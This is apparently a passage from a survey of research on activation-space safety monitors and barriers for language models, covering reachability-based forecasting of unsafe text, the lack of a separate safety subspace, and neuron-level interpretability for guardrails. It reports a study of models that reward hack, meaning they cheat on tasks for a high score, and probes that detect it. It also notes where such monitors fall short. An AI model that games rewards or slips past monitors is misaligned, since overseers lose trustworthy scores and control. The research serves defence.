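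The labels add a further error because Tran and colleagues label a whole answer as safe or unsafe and give that label to the activation at every token. A harmful answer may begin with the same polite words as a harmless one, so the barrier learns from near-identical activations with opposite labels. But labelling the early tokens helps the barrier react before the harmful part appears.

Reachability methods can be used to detect unsafe text before a model writes it. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat text generation as motion through activation space and learn a safety value for each point. This value estimates the worst course the text could take. A robot's value function instead assumes the best possible future actions, which would be of little use here because a language model can avoid harm at almost any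 point by ending its answer. Their monitor forecasts unsafe text several tokens ahead, and a filter makes a small change to the activation when the monitor predicts unsafe text. They report earlier and more accurate detection than competing methods on several models, and fewer unsafe continuations without a loss of coherence.

The related paper *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies control theory to guardrails for generative AI. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) uses a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as a system approaches the edge of its allowed region.

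### Whether safety has a space of its own

A boundary in activation space is easier to enforce without side effects if the model represents safety separately from everything else. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports no distinct safety subspace in either the activations or the weight changes that training produces. A subspace consists of all combinations of a few chosen directions. The researchers compared the subspaces that useful and harmful prompts activate most strongly. These overlapped more than chance would predict, and the amount of overlap depended more on the model than on whether the prompts were harmful.

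A safe region can exist even when harmful and harmless prompts share the same subspace. Suppose harmless prompts produce the activations (u1, u2) = (1, 4) and (2, 5), and harmful ones produce (4, 1) and (5, 2). Both groups use both coordinates, but the rule u1 ≤ u2 separates them. Enforcing the rule on (4, 1) moves it to the nearest allowed point, (2.5, 2.5), which changes two coordinates that harmless text also depends on. Shared directions could therefore explain why stronger steering made Qwen2-1.5B refuse harmless requests and lose general knowledge.

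Other evidence supports some kind of boundary. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, or earn a high score by cheating on a task, and presents probes that detect it. The boundary between safe and harmful text is probably not flat in the original activations, since the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.9% to 2.9% when Tran and colleagues replaced their 14 curved barriers with linear ones.

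The 14 barriers do not correspond to 14 separate concepts either, because a barrier trained on one category of harm also prevented much of the harm in others. This overlap is useful for a defence, but an engineer could not assume that switching off the barrier for one category would affect only that category.

### How readable single neurons are

Like a robot's latent, a language model's activation lacks identifiability, so its individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Neurons are less arbitrary. Each neuron computes one number from the activation, applies a nonlinear function to it, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the activation. Mixing two neurons before the nonlinear function would change the result, so training settles on particular neurons, though they may not mean anything to people.

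For years researchers believed that most neurons in language models did not represent a single concept. In 2023, Anthropic researchers reported in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that one neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, networks that try to split activations into features with clearer meanings.

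In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neurons were already mostly readable. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

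Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on another model from the same family. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Automated agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model, given only a description, could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons combine unrelated jobs.

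In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the activation as well as what triggers it. One neuron in a Llama model has triggers that look unrelated, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" for both. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

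### What readable neurons would change

An engineer who can interpret neurons could write a constraint without labelled examples, for instance by choosing neurons whose descriptions concern weapons and limiting their combined activity. A reviewer could then check whether each neuron belongs on the list, which nobody can do with the weights of a polytope facet. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested parts of this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the chosen neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

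A constraint can be easy to understand and still be wrong. A neuron for weapons is active in a history lesson as well as in a request for instructions, so the engineer has to specify how the constraint should distinguish them. Descriptions of neurons are also most precise for strong activations. Weak activations have little effect on average prediction error, but a safety constraint has to hold even in unusual cases that barely affect the average.

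IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose. Nanda also doubts that reading neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* illustrates the concern with a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a dangerous plan only when a neuron for socks is also active. A half-space could forbid that combination by limiting the sum of the two activations, but someone would first have to know which neurons to include. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs.
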